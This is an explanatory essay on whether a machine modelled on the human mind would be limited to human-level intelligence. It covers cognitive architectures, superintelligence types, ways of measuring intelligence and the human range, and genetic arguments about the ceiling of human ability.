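# Would machines modelled on the human mind be limited to human levels of intelligence?

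## What is the claim that a human-like machine would stay at human level?

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) hold that a machine built to think as people do, with something like human emotions and a human social life, would stay within the human range of intelligence. That range is the spread of ability from the least to the most able people on a stated task or scale. This view, here called the limit claim, covers only machines modelled on the human mind, so a pocket calculator that beats everyone at arithmetic is not a counterexample.

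The limit claim also differs from the view that machines can never match people, which Landgrebe and Smith defend in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a form that runs on a computer. Someone who holds the limit claim accepts that a machine could reach human-level intelligence, but expects it to stop there.

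Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, uses "humanlike" for the form of an intelligence and "human-level" for its degree. A mind with a thoroughly alien form might still perform about as well as a person. The limit claim is that any mind with a human form can be at most as intelligent as a human.

### The architecture of a mind

An engineer who wants to copy a mind's design rather than its knowledge needs an account of that design. The usual account is a cognitive architecture, the fixed structures of a mind (memory systems, learning mechanisms, control of attention and action) within which knowledge and skills operate. Rosenbloom expresses this semi-formally as system = architecture + variations, where the variations are whatever may change over time. In a mind with goals, the variations are its memories, so learning Portuguese changes the variations but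 not the architecture.

Researchers have been writing such architectures as computer programs for decades. According to Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird in *Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research yields a foundational understanding*, the AI pioneer Allen Newell proposed in 1990 that researchers stop studying mental capabilities in isolation and develop "unified theories of cognition" that cover all of human thought. A cognitive architecture in the software sense is a program that implements such a theory, so that researchers can run it and see where the theory fails. The two best known are Soar, which Newell and John Laird developed, and ACT-R, from John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University. One survey found nearly fifty architectures in active use.

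Although there are fifty rival blueprints for the mind, attendees at a 2013 symposium were surprised to find that they generally agreed with a closing summary of the field's consensus, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *2017 Symposium*. Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom wrote up that consensus in 2017 as a "standard model of the mind", borrowing the phrase from particle physics. It is now called the Common Model of Cognition and is still in use. For example, *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) takes ACT-R and Soar as its two representative architectures.

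In the Common Model, a working memory holds the current situation and connects the other parts, which are a long-term procedural memory for skills, a long-term declarative memory for facts, and modules for perception and movement. When a driver reaches a red light at a junction, perception records in working memory that the light is red. Procedural memory, which consists of rule-like structures, compares its rules with that content, and a rule for braking at red lights matches. The rule sends a command to the movement module, and the driver brakes. If the driver had needed a fact, such as the way to the station, a rule would have sent a request to declarative memory, and the answer would have appeared in working memory for use in a later step.

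*Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) gives several of the sixteen assumptions that accompany this diagram. Processing runs in parallel within and across the modules, but behaviour is sequential because each cognitive cycle makes one decision, which takes about 50 milliseconds in humans. Planning and other complex behaviour come from long strings of these cycles, and the model has no separate planning module. Learning happens as a side effect of whatever the mind is doing. The model is deliberately incomplete because it includes only what the field agrees a human-like mind must have, and nobody can run it as a program. Some brain imaging supports it. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) reports a comparison in which a network laid out on the Common Model explained brain-scan data far better than several alternative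 layouts.

An architecture in this sense does not fix the mind's size or speed. The cycle takes 50 milliseconds in humans, but a computer might run the same cycle in a thousandth of the time. Declarative memory might hold one lifetime's facts or the contents of a national library. Anyone who makes the limit claim therefore has to say whether it concerns the design alone or also versions of the design that are larger or faster than any person.

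### Four ways of being human-like

"Human-like" means similar to people in some respect, and writers on this subject have at least four respects in mind.

A machine can be human-like in its behaviour. It passes the Turing test if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's, so the test measures only behaviour. Rosenbloom observes that the test implicitly covers many of the discernible features of a human-level mind, but a machine may pass by any internal means.

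A machine can also resemble a human in its architecture. Laird helped develop Rosie, an AI built on Soar that takes instruction in English from a human teacher. Rosie has learned 60 puzzles and games this way, and it applies what it learns in one game to the next. It resembles a person in how its memories are arranged and in how it learns, from a little experience and some explanation, though it wouldn't pass for a person in conversation.

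A machine might also share human motives and emotions. The Common Model contains none so far, which some of the researchers who developed it regard as a serious gap. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024) proposes two additional modules. One monitors the rest of the system for signs such as surprise and familiarity. The other combines those signs with perception and the state of the body to produce a short list of numbers, such as how pleasant and how arousing the situation is. Those numbers may then alter which action the system selects and which memories it retrieves. Participants in the workshop where the idea began did not reach a consensus on this version, so emotion remains a proposal. The modules also would not settle whether the machine feels anything. Rosenbloom reserves the word "feeling" for a sensation that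 "truly matters" to whatever has it, and concedes that his own earlier attempt to build emotion into an architecture did not achieve that.

Last, a machine can resemble a human in brain structure. Spaun, from the University of Waterloo, performs simple cognitive tasks using 2.5 million artificial neurons that communicate in spikes, as biological neurons do. The extreme case is whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. Nobody has achieved this for a human being. Brain-like artificial general intelligence would resemble the brain more loosely, using its main learning and motivational algorithms without copying any individual brain.

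A machine can be like people in one of these ways and not in another. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, learns from an enormous body of human writing and can converse much as people do. Yet *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes a design for a general AI system, says that such models fall short of the Common Model in so many ways that only radical changes to their architecture could fix this. An argument that human emotions would hold a machine back does not apply to one that resembles people only in how it talks, and an argument based on the slowness of neurons does not apply to Soar.

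### General intelligence and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a very wide range of cognitive tasks, whether or not it works as a human mind does. Rosenbloom, Lebiere and Laird take the human mind as their guide to building AGI because it is the one system proven to be generally intelligent, but they accept that a fundamentally different approach might also work. The claim that a human-like machine would stay at human level would not cover an AGI built that way.

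In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and he distinguishes three kinds. A speed superintelligence is a human-like mind run faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many minds that work together and far outperform any one of them. A quality superintelligence thinks better, roughly as people think better than chimpanzees.

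Even if a human-like design limits the quality of a machine's thought, on Bostrom's division the machine could still be superhuman in speed. A simulated physicist who did a century of work in an afternoon would have the same sort of ideas as other physicists, but far more of them in that time. Whether that physicist is within the human range depends on whether we measure output per hour or the hardest problem solved with unlimited time.

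### The argument in premises

The limit claim has no standard statement. Different writers hold different parts of it, and few if any hold them all. Put together, the parts make an argument:

1. The human design yields abilities within the human range and none above it.
2. Nobody can remove the limits of that design without also losing the likeness to people.
3. Human emotions and social life belong to the design, and they hold ability down.
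4. Therefore a machine modelled on the human mind would stay within the human range.

The premise that a human-like design would yield human-level intelligence draws on how similarly people are built. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) sets out a "superficially plausible" argument that, because the brains of the slowest people are almost identical to those of the sharpest, human intelligence must occupy a very narrow band in the range of possible intelligence. If so, a faithful copy of the human design should fall within that band. Not everyone who works from the human design expects this. *OpenCog Hyperon* describes a design that is meant to fulfil every part of the Common Model, yet the paper's full title contains the phrase "at the Human Level and Beyond" in reference to AGI.

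The argument needs its premise about removing limits because a faithful copy of the human mind is different from an improved one. The closest thing to a defence of that premise is The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay by the technology writer Kevin Kelly. In principle one computer can imitate any other, but Kelly points out that this assumes unlimited time and memory. In real time the material matters, and he concludes that very human-like thought requires very human-like living tissue. He expects large, complex minds running on silicon to be unlike ours. Artificial brains made of wet tissue would be more like ours, but the closer the tissue came to the real thing, the cheaper it would be to have a child instead. Kelly does not say that such a brain would be limited to human level, and he lists a mind like a human one, only faster, among the minds that would surpass us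 in some way. His essay supports the idea that a human-like mind needs human-like biology, but a defender of the limit claim would also have to argue that this biology brings human limits with it.

The sources give more support to the first half of the premise about emotions and social life, that a human-like machine would have them, than to the second, that they would limit its intelligence. Rosenbloom counts feelings, collaboration and socialisation among the ingredients of what he calls full-spectrum intelligence, and defines human-like intelligence as a variety of it, so a machine without them would not be fully human-like. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that no program that only played chess would ever beat everyone. He thought the programs that could do so would be general intelligences, as temperamental as people, and that one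 of them might decline a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the chess computer Deep Blue had played the world champion Garry Kasparov, and calls the prediction "thoroughly disproved by the event". But Deep Blue had no general intelligence, so its success leaves open whether a general intelligence would also be temperamental. Hofstadter's imagined program can beat everyone despite its temperament, so the claim that temperament limits intelligence needs a separate argument. The overall argument doesn't depend on that claim, because if the first two premises hold, the conclusion follows even for a machine with no emotions.

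Another argument is that no mind of any design could exceed ours in kind, so a human-like one could not either. Kelly asks what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence "is not us". Rosenbloom makes the doubt more exact by treating human intelligence as an approximation to an ideal, such as always choosing the best action given what one senses, remembers and wants. Runaway growth would require each generation of machines to design a successor that is better by a percentage that never shrinks, and he sees no clear sign of enough room for improvement, at least beyond a small number of generations. For illustration, suppose intelligence could be measured against the ideal and people scored half. Machines that improved by a tenth each generation would almost reach the ideal after seven generations, at just under twice the human score. The physicist David Deutsch reaches a related conclusion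 from a different premise, that human minds can already understand anything that can be understood, given enough time and memory.

This argument does not depend on the machine being human-like, so it would limit an alien design just as much. Refuting it would not affect the numbered premises.

### Could not, would not, or need not

The claim that a human-like machine would stay at human level may mean any of three things, and different evidence would refute each one.

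The strongest version of the claim is that a human-like machine *could not* exceed the human level. A single machine that was clearly both human-like and beyond the human range would refute it. A defender can always reply that the machine stopped being human-like when it surpassed people, but then the claim becomes true by definition and no longer predicts anything. To avoid this, one has to specify how a machine must resemble people before looking at how well it performs.

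A weaker version of the claim is that such a machine would not exceed people by default. Engineers who copied the human design unchanged would get human ability, and going further would take an extra step, such as faster hardware or a larger memory. This version would still be true if someone built a superhuman machine by taking such a step. How reassuring it is depends on how hard the step is and who would want to take it.

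The weakest version of the claim is that designers could build a human-like machine that stays at human level. They would have to engineer and maintain its human-likeness. *Cognitive Emulation*, from the AI company Conjecture, proposes emulating human-like reasoning to get systems with predictable bounds. Someone can accept this version and still think that most human-like machines would far exceed human level.

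### What forecasts have to do with it

If all human ability fits into the narrow band discussed in Grace's article, AI development will probably cross that band very quickly, and machines will be superhuman before anyone notices that they are nearly human. There would be no long period in which machines were employable but not especially bright. The limit claim rests on the same premise about a shared human design but leads to nearly the opposite forecast, at least for machines that follow that design, which would enter the band and stay there. So a forecaster who expects AGI to come from copying the mind or the brain needs a view on the limit claim before predicting what comes after AGI.

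Forecasters currently expect superhuman AI soon. The forecasting group Sentinel, for example, expects it around 2028. Such forecasts are based mostly on progress in large language models, whose designers did not set out to copy a human cognitive architecture. If the claim of a human-level limit is about machines that copy the mind's architecture or the brain's structure, it could be true without changing those dates. If learning from human writing is enough to make a machine human-like in the relevant respect, the claim also applies to the most capable systems in existence, and their record is evidence for or against it.

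## How are levels of intelligence compared, and how wide is the human range?

IQ, the best-known measure of intelligence, does not work above the top of the human range, so testing whether a human-like machine would stay within that range requires a different measure.

### Ranks among people

An IQ score ranks a person against other people, expressed as a position on a bell curve. Test publishers give the test to a large sample of people, set the average score at 100, and space the other scores so that 15 points make one standard deviation, the usual unit of spread. Someone with an IQ of 130 did better than about 98% of people. The scale has no true zero, so ratios between scores are meaningless, and a score of 130 does not indicate 30% more intelligence than a score of 100.

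IQ ranks people against one another. If the scores of the world's eight billion people followed the normal curve exactly, the highest would be about 195. Only one person in roughly a hundred thousand billion billion would have an IQ of 250. Far fewer people than that have ever lived, so no test publisher could find out which answers should earn that score. If a machine got every question right, that would show only that the test was too easy for it.

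IQ tests are also much less informative when the test-taker isn't human. A short set of puzzles is a useful test for people because skill at puzzles tends to go with other skills, but that correlation holds, at best, only in humans. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that language models already beat the average person on such tests, and that this does not establish human-level general intelligence.

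Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed a percentile scheme for machines in *Levels of AGI* (2023). An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. The scheme grades breadth separately, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. The top level has no upper limit, so the scheme can show that a machine has surpassed people but not by how much. A machine slightly better than the world champion and one that no champion could follow would both be superhuman.

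### A score over every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in 2007 that makes no reference to people. They picture an agent that deals with its environment in steps. At each step it acts, then receives an observation and a reward. Its intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, defined as a rule that gives its next action for any history of actions, observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so an environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and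 one with a 13-bit program has an eighth of that. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score, which is high if the agent does well in many environments, with the simplest counting most.

This scale continues above the human range. Its maximum is the score of an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward under those weights, and every person and machine falls somewhere below it. Nobody can say where, because no program can compute K for every environment. The score is therefore a definition rather than a test that anyone can run. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. Changing the language can shift weight from one simple environment to another, which can reverse the ranking of two agents that are good at different things.

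### Scores on human abilities

A more practical approach is to list the abilities that psychologists find in people and score a machine on each. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities based on a century of test results. It defines AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of these abilities. Each of the ten abilities counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. These are still the latest scores on the project's website, although far stronger models have appeared since.

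The method works well for finding where a machine falls short of people, but it can't measure how far a machine exceeds them, because each ability is worth at most ten points. A system that does arithmetic a million times faster than an adult gets no credit for the difference.

The total also depends on the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could score nine points for processing speed even if it could not retain anything between sessions, and doubts that such a system counts as generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total. They also accept that other weightings could be reasonable.

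GPT-5's actual marks show how much the weights matter. The person in this table is an invented example of someone who left school early and has good eyes, ears and memory.

| Ability (marks out of 10) | GPT-5 | Person |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 9 | 5 |
| Reading and writing | 10 | 6 |
| Mathematics | 10 | 3 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 7 | 6 |
| Working memory | 4 | 7 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 8 |
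| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 7 |
| Visual processing | 4 | 8 |
| Auditory processing | 6 | 8 |
| Speed | 3 | 7 |
| **Total, equal weights** | **57%** | **65%** |
| **Total, desk-work weights** | **79%** | **55%** |

The person scores higher than GPT-5 under equal weights, which reward breadth. An employer who wants someone to write reports from documents might instead give 20% of the weight to each of the first four abilities and divide the remaining 20% among the other six. GPT-5 then scores 79 points, 72 of them from the first four abilities, and the person scores 55, with 40 from those four. Both weightings are defensible. An employer who thought that no strength could make up for a missing ability might multiply the ten marks together and take the tenth root, which gives the person about 63% and GPT-5 zero.

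The ranking of real machines also depends on the task. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A high rank on the index doesn't guarantee competence at a job. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

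### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do a large set of tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI system on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the human time. The system's time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That is the time people need, and AI systems are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. GPT-5's results also varied among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people an hour and a half to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third,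 failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have since grown too long for METR's earlier tasks to measure precisely. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few tasks were long enough to separate the best models, and for many of the long ones METR could only guess how much time a person would need. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published an update with longer tasks in November, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the main figures from The Information: recent models, including GPT-6 Astra,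 can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The doubling time is the more trustworthy of those two numbers. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's earlier analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the ordinary difference in speed between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92.

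Equal steps along the axis also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for machines than 2-minute tasks. An AI's horizon can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The choice of tasks matters too, as METR (2026) acknowledged when it enlarged its suite. Most of METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, but much paid work has neither. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that at a success rate of 80%, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's reports about its internal work, and 41 times as long as those based on Google's. METR's November update included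 some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A time horizon can show that a machine is above the human range only in speed or quantity of work. If a system could complete, in half of its attempts, a task that would take an expert a hundred years, it could do more than any one person can do in a career. Tasks are placed on the axis by how long they take a person, measured or guessed, so the axis can't include a problem that no person could solve in any amount of time. It therefore can't measure what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence.

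### Best performance and reliable performance

All these scores depend on how many tries a machine gets and how many must succeed. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much this matters with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. They wrote the questions in families of four with the same logic but different details. They kept only questions that at least one leading model had got wrong, and only families whose original question at least three of four people had solved. They then asked 18 newer models each question six times, and calculated how often a model would get a single try right, at least one of sixteen tries at a family right (four at each question), and all sixteen right.

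| Model | A single try | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The weakest of the 18 models is almost as good as the strongest in the middle column but far behind in the last, because small error rates compound over sixteen tries. On average, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from questions that a model got wrong every time. The other half came from questions that it sometimes got right, so it had the ability but did not use it consistently.

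A claim that a machine has reached human level on these questions may be true for one column and false for another, and the human entries are hard to estimate because each person answered each question only once. Individuals were right 90.8% of the time on the final set. If their mistakes fell at random, a person with that success rate would get sixteen in a row right about 21% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, since someone who has understood a puzzle tends to get it right again. People would have to be given the same question several times to show how much of the gap between best and reliable performance is peculiar to machines.

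The choice between these numbers matters for the claim that human-like machines would stay at human level. To judge whether a machine could make a discovery beyond any person, we should look at its best performance, because one success in a thousand tries is enough if people can recognise it. Its worst performance is the relevant measure of whether it could run a power station.

### How wide is the human range?

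David Wechsler, the psychologist behind the most widely used IQ tests, tried to measure the spread of human ability directly in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935). He collected measurements that have a true zero, such as running speed and the number of digits a person can repeat from memory. He found that, leaving out the rarest extremes, the best performance was rarely more than three times the worst.

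Differences in output between workers grow with the complexity of the job. In 1990, John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch pooled studies of individual output and found a standard deviation of about 19% of average output in simple jobs and 48% in complex ones. A worker one standard deviation above average therefore produces about one and a half times as much as a worker one standard deviation below in a simple job, and nearly three times as much in a complex one. Ratios stop making sense for the hardest work, such as proving difficult new theorems, because most people would prove none in a working lifetime, while a few prove several.

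If the human range is as narrow as Wechsler's ratios suggest, a copy of an average human mind running a few times as fast as the original would score above that range on most timed tests of simple skills.

Another way to measure the human range is by how long machines took to cross it. AI Impacts, the research project where Grace published the argument about a narrow band, has done this for several tasks. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any person, and Go programs took 30 years or more. For these games at least, the human range was wide.

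Go programs crossed the human range unevenly, taking far longer to get from a child's level to a professional's than from there to the top. Scott Alexander's 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ* says that in 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it an eleven-stone head start. In September 2015 no program had yet beaten a professional in a fair game. Six months later, one beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one.

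A more recent crossing, on ARC-AGI-3, was faster. In this test, the player enters an unfamiliar environment without instructions and must work out what to do. When the test launched in March, Harvey (2026) reported in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* that people scored 100% and leading models under 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the next two models. Before the end of the year, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 99.9%. OpenAI may have used a different set of environments, but that is unlikely to explain such a large jump. Years are an imperfect measure, though, because they also reflect how much money and computing power developers spend on a task. Far more of both went into AI in 2026 than into chess programs in 1970.

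The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people overestimate how widely human intelligence varies because they picture a scale that runs only from the village idiot to Einstein, the extremes of the minds they deal with. On a scale that also includes a mouse and a chimpanzee, the idiot and Einstein are almost at the same point, with a lot of room beyond them.

Alexander's FAQ supports this picture with biology. Evolution took about fifty million years and redesigned several brain structures to get from the first rat-like animals to chimpanzees. Getting from chimpanzees to humans took about five million years and minor changes. The difference between an average person and Einstein required no evolution, only the random variation found in any generation. Alexander therefore replaces a scale that puts the village idiot at 60 and Einstein at 200 with one that puts the idiot at 90, the average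 person at 98 and Einstein at 100. Machines that gain two points a year would take seventy years to go from the idiot's level to Einstein's on the original scale, and five years on the revised one.

The biology measures how much evolutionary work separates one brain from another, which may be a poor guide to how differently the brains perform. Grace answers the argument by noting that breaking a machine takes much less work than designing one. Two wheelbarrows may be identical except that one is missing its wheel, and only the other is any use. If people differ mostly in how many small faults their brains contain, they could share almost the same design and still differ enormously in what they can do. The record in chess and Go fits that reading better than it fits Yudkowsky's, at least for single skills. His argument is stronger against the idea that Einstein marks a natural upper limit.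 Nothing in the biology suggests that evolution reached the best possible brain with ours, and the spread among living people may understate what human genes allow.

### Can one scale hold every kind of mind?

Yudkowsky places a mouse, an idiot and Einstein on one line, which assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale. Kevin Kelly rejected this assumption in his 2017 essay on the myth of superhuman AI. He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but that doesn't place it above or below us on a general scale of intelligence.

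Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop the objection. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and general intelligence as the capacity to do so across a broad range of goals and environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to sort them into types or decide how much each type should count. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, someone can always build another that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer. The comparison between the invented person and GPT-5 in the table above is an example.

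They also think that human ability is a bad standard to build a scale around. The standard changes, as it did when machines learned to play chess and people stopped treating the game as a high point of intellect. It also favours what our species happens to do well. People pick up language easily, but they reason badly about abstract propositions and can hold very little in working memory, so a scale designed by a creature with other strengths would place us differently. A single absurd mistake doesn't prove a machine unintelligent either. Optical illusions reliably fool people, and nobody takes this as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

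One reply is that abilities tend to rise and fall together, so the exact weight given to each hardly matters. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that a single common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's test scores. Treating AI models like people taking a battery of tests, Krakauer found that one factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores among 19 models on five benchmarks. By that measure, ranking those models on a single scale makes more sense than ranking people on one.

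The figure is somewhat inflated. Later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything, which produces correlations however their abilities are structured, and all the models learn from much the same text. In the newest group Krakauer examined, which was tested on a slightly different set of benchmarks, the share fell to 64%. That group contained only four models, so the drop may be due to chance.

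A more serious problem for this reply is that ranking models and ranking people separately does not produce a single ranking of both. Kelly and colleagues found that people and models have trouble with different things. In the full set of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks and best on visual ones, while the models did best on the mathematical tasks and worst on the visual ones. Across 19 finer categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so what was easy for one tended to be hard for the other. The people and the models answered partly different sets of questions, all of which the researchers had picked to make models fail, so one can compare the order of difficulty but not the scores. Still, the order is the opposite of what one would expect if people and models shared a general ability.

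A better reply doesn't need a single scale. If one mind is better than another at every ability on the list, it scores higher overall whatever positive weights the abilities are given. If GPT-5 had a higher mark than the person on every ability, no employer could reverse the result by changing the weights. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires roughly this. When two minds are each better at different things, their ranking depends on the weights, but a mind that is better at nearly everything is superior in a clear sense.

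Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a mind will arrive soon. They expect people to keep some advantages over even extremely capable machines as long as the machines' architecture differs from ours. But this is a forecast about what engineers will build, and it doesn't show that "more intelligent than any human" is meaningless.

Their argument is also weakest when applied to a machine modelled on the human mind. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us and "strange" to the degree that it does not, and they regard today's AI as the strangest intelligence people have met. A machine that closely copied our architecture would be far more familiar. Its strengths and weaknesses would be roughly the same as ours, so comparing it with a person would be much like comparing two people, which ordinary tests do reasonably well. Comparison would become difficult again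 if its designers enlarged one part, say by giving it a hundred times our working memory, and left everything else unchanged.

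## Is the best human mind the best the human design allows?

The most able person who has ever lived is only the best the human design has produced so far. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu argues that gene variants people already carry could combine to produce a mind as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann's as von Neumann's was beyond an ordinary person's. A genome made entirely of human variants would reasonably count as a human design. If Hsu is right, the limit claim's first premise, that this design yields nothing above the human range, is false.

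### Adding up small advantages

Many gene variants each have a tiny effect on intelligence. Hsu puts the number at roughly ten thousand, though this estimate is shaky because the signal he was looking for was smaller than the noise in his data. Nobody has the better version of every variant, and Hsu's argument considers what would happen if someone did.

The simplest model supposes that N variants raise intelligence, all by the same amount, and that each has a frequency of one half. A person has two copies of every gene, one from each parent, so there are 2N places where a helpful variant may or may not sit. Each place is like a coin toss. The average person therefore has N helpful copies, and the standard deviation is √(2N × ½ × ½), or √(N/2). The best possible genotype has all 2N, which is N more than average. Measured in standard deviations, its lead over the average is:

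N / √(N/2) = √(2N)

With 1,000 variants, the average person has 1,000 of the 2,000 possible helpful copies, and one standard deviation is about 22 copies. The best genotype has all 2,000, which puts it about 45 standard deviations above the mean. With 10,000 variants, the best genotype is about 141 standard deviations above the mean.

Humans so far have covered very little of that range. About 100 billion people have ever lived, and if their ability followed the normal curve, the best of them would be about 6.7 standard deviations above average. In the model with 1,000 variants, that person has about 1,150 helpful copies and lacks the other 850. Getting all 2,000 by chance is as likely as tossing 2,000 heads in a row. On this model, the highest ability on record depends mostly on how many people have lived, and is almost no guide to the highest ability the design allows.

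The model works only if the effects add up, and Hsu gives several reasons to think that they roughly do. One comes from families. The IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at 0.77. For ordinary siblings raised apart, who share about half of the genes that vary, the figure is 0.38, which is almost exactly half. If high intelligence required special combinations of genes, siblings would be less alike than that, because they would seldom inherit a whole combination. (The samples were small, at 87 and 144 pairs.)

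Selective breeding gives another reason to think that the human design allows better minds than the best so far. Breeders have selected one line of maize for high oil content and another for low for more than a hundred generations, and the lines now differ in oil content by about 32 times the original population's standard deviation. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, and farm hens lay nearly one a day. Probably no wild hen ever laid as many eggs as an ordinary farm hen, although breeders started with the genes of wild hens.

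### Why 45 standard deviations is not a forecast

In an article for Nautilus, Hsu converts a lead of a hundred standard deviations into more than 1,000 IQ points, then concedes that IQ scores may have no meaning in that range. Freethought Blogs' *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) criticizes the use of IQ at this range and ridicules the idea that one can simply turn every gene up to its maximum. The criticism of the scale is correct, because there is nobody to rank at 1,000, but a mind could still be much better than ours at mathematics without having a meaningful IQ.

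The number also depends heavily on its assumptions. Hsu gets his hundred by ignoring how common each variant is, yet he believes that most of the variants that matter are rare and harmful. In his own example with 10,000 variants, the average person carries 1,000 harmful ones and someone three standard deviations above average carries 900. At that rate, a person with none would be 30 standard deviations above average. The gain is smaller because most people already have most of the good versions. Upbringing and luck reduce it further. If genes explained only half of the variation in test scores, the lead of 45 in the simple model would shrink to about 32.

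A more serious objection is that effects which add up among living people may stop adding up far beyond them, much as a curve can look straight over a short stretch but bend further along. Hsu defends additivity partly by pointing out that when harmful variants are rare, any two that interact seldom occur in the same person, so differences between people look additive even if the underlying biology isn't. That supports using the additive model to compare two students, but gives little reason to trust it for a genome unlike any that has existed. For example, breeders have already raised hens' rate of laying thirtyfold but cannot do so again, whatever variants remain, because a hen takes about a day to form an egg.

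Genetic variants also have more than one effect. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) give the example of ε4, a variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but makes childhood diarrhoea less common. A genome chosen only for intelligence might produce a person who is sickly or could not survive. This matters less for a machine modelled on the mind than for a child, because the machine has no gut to keep healthy.

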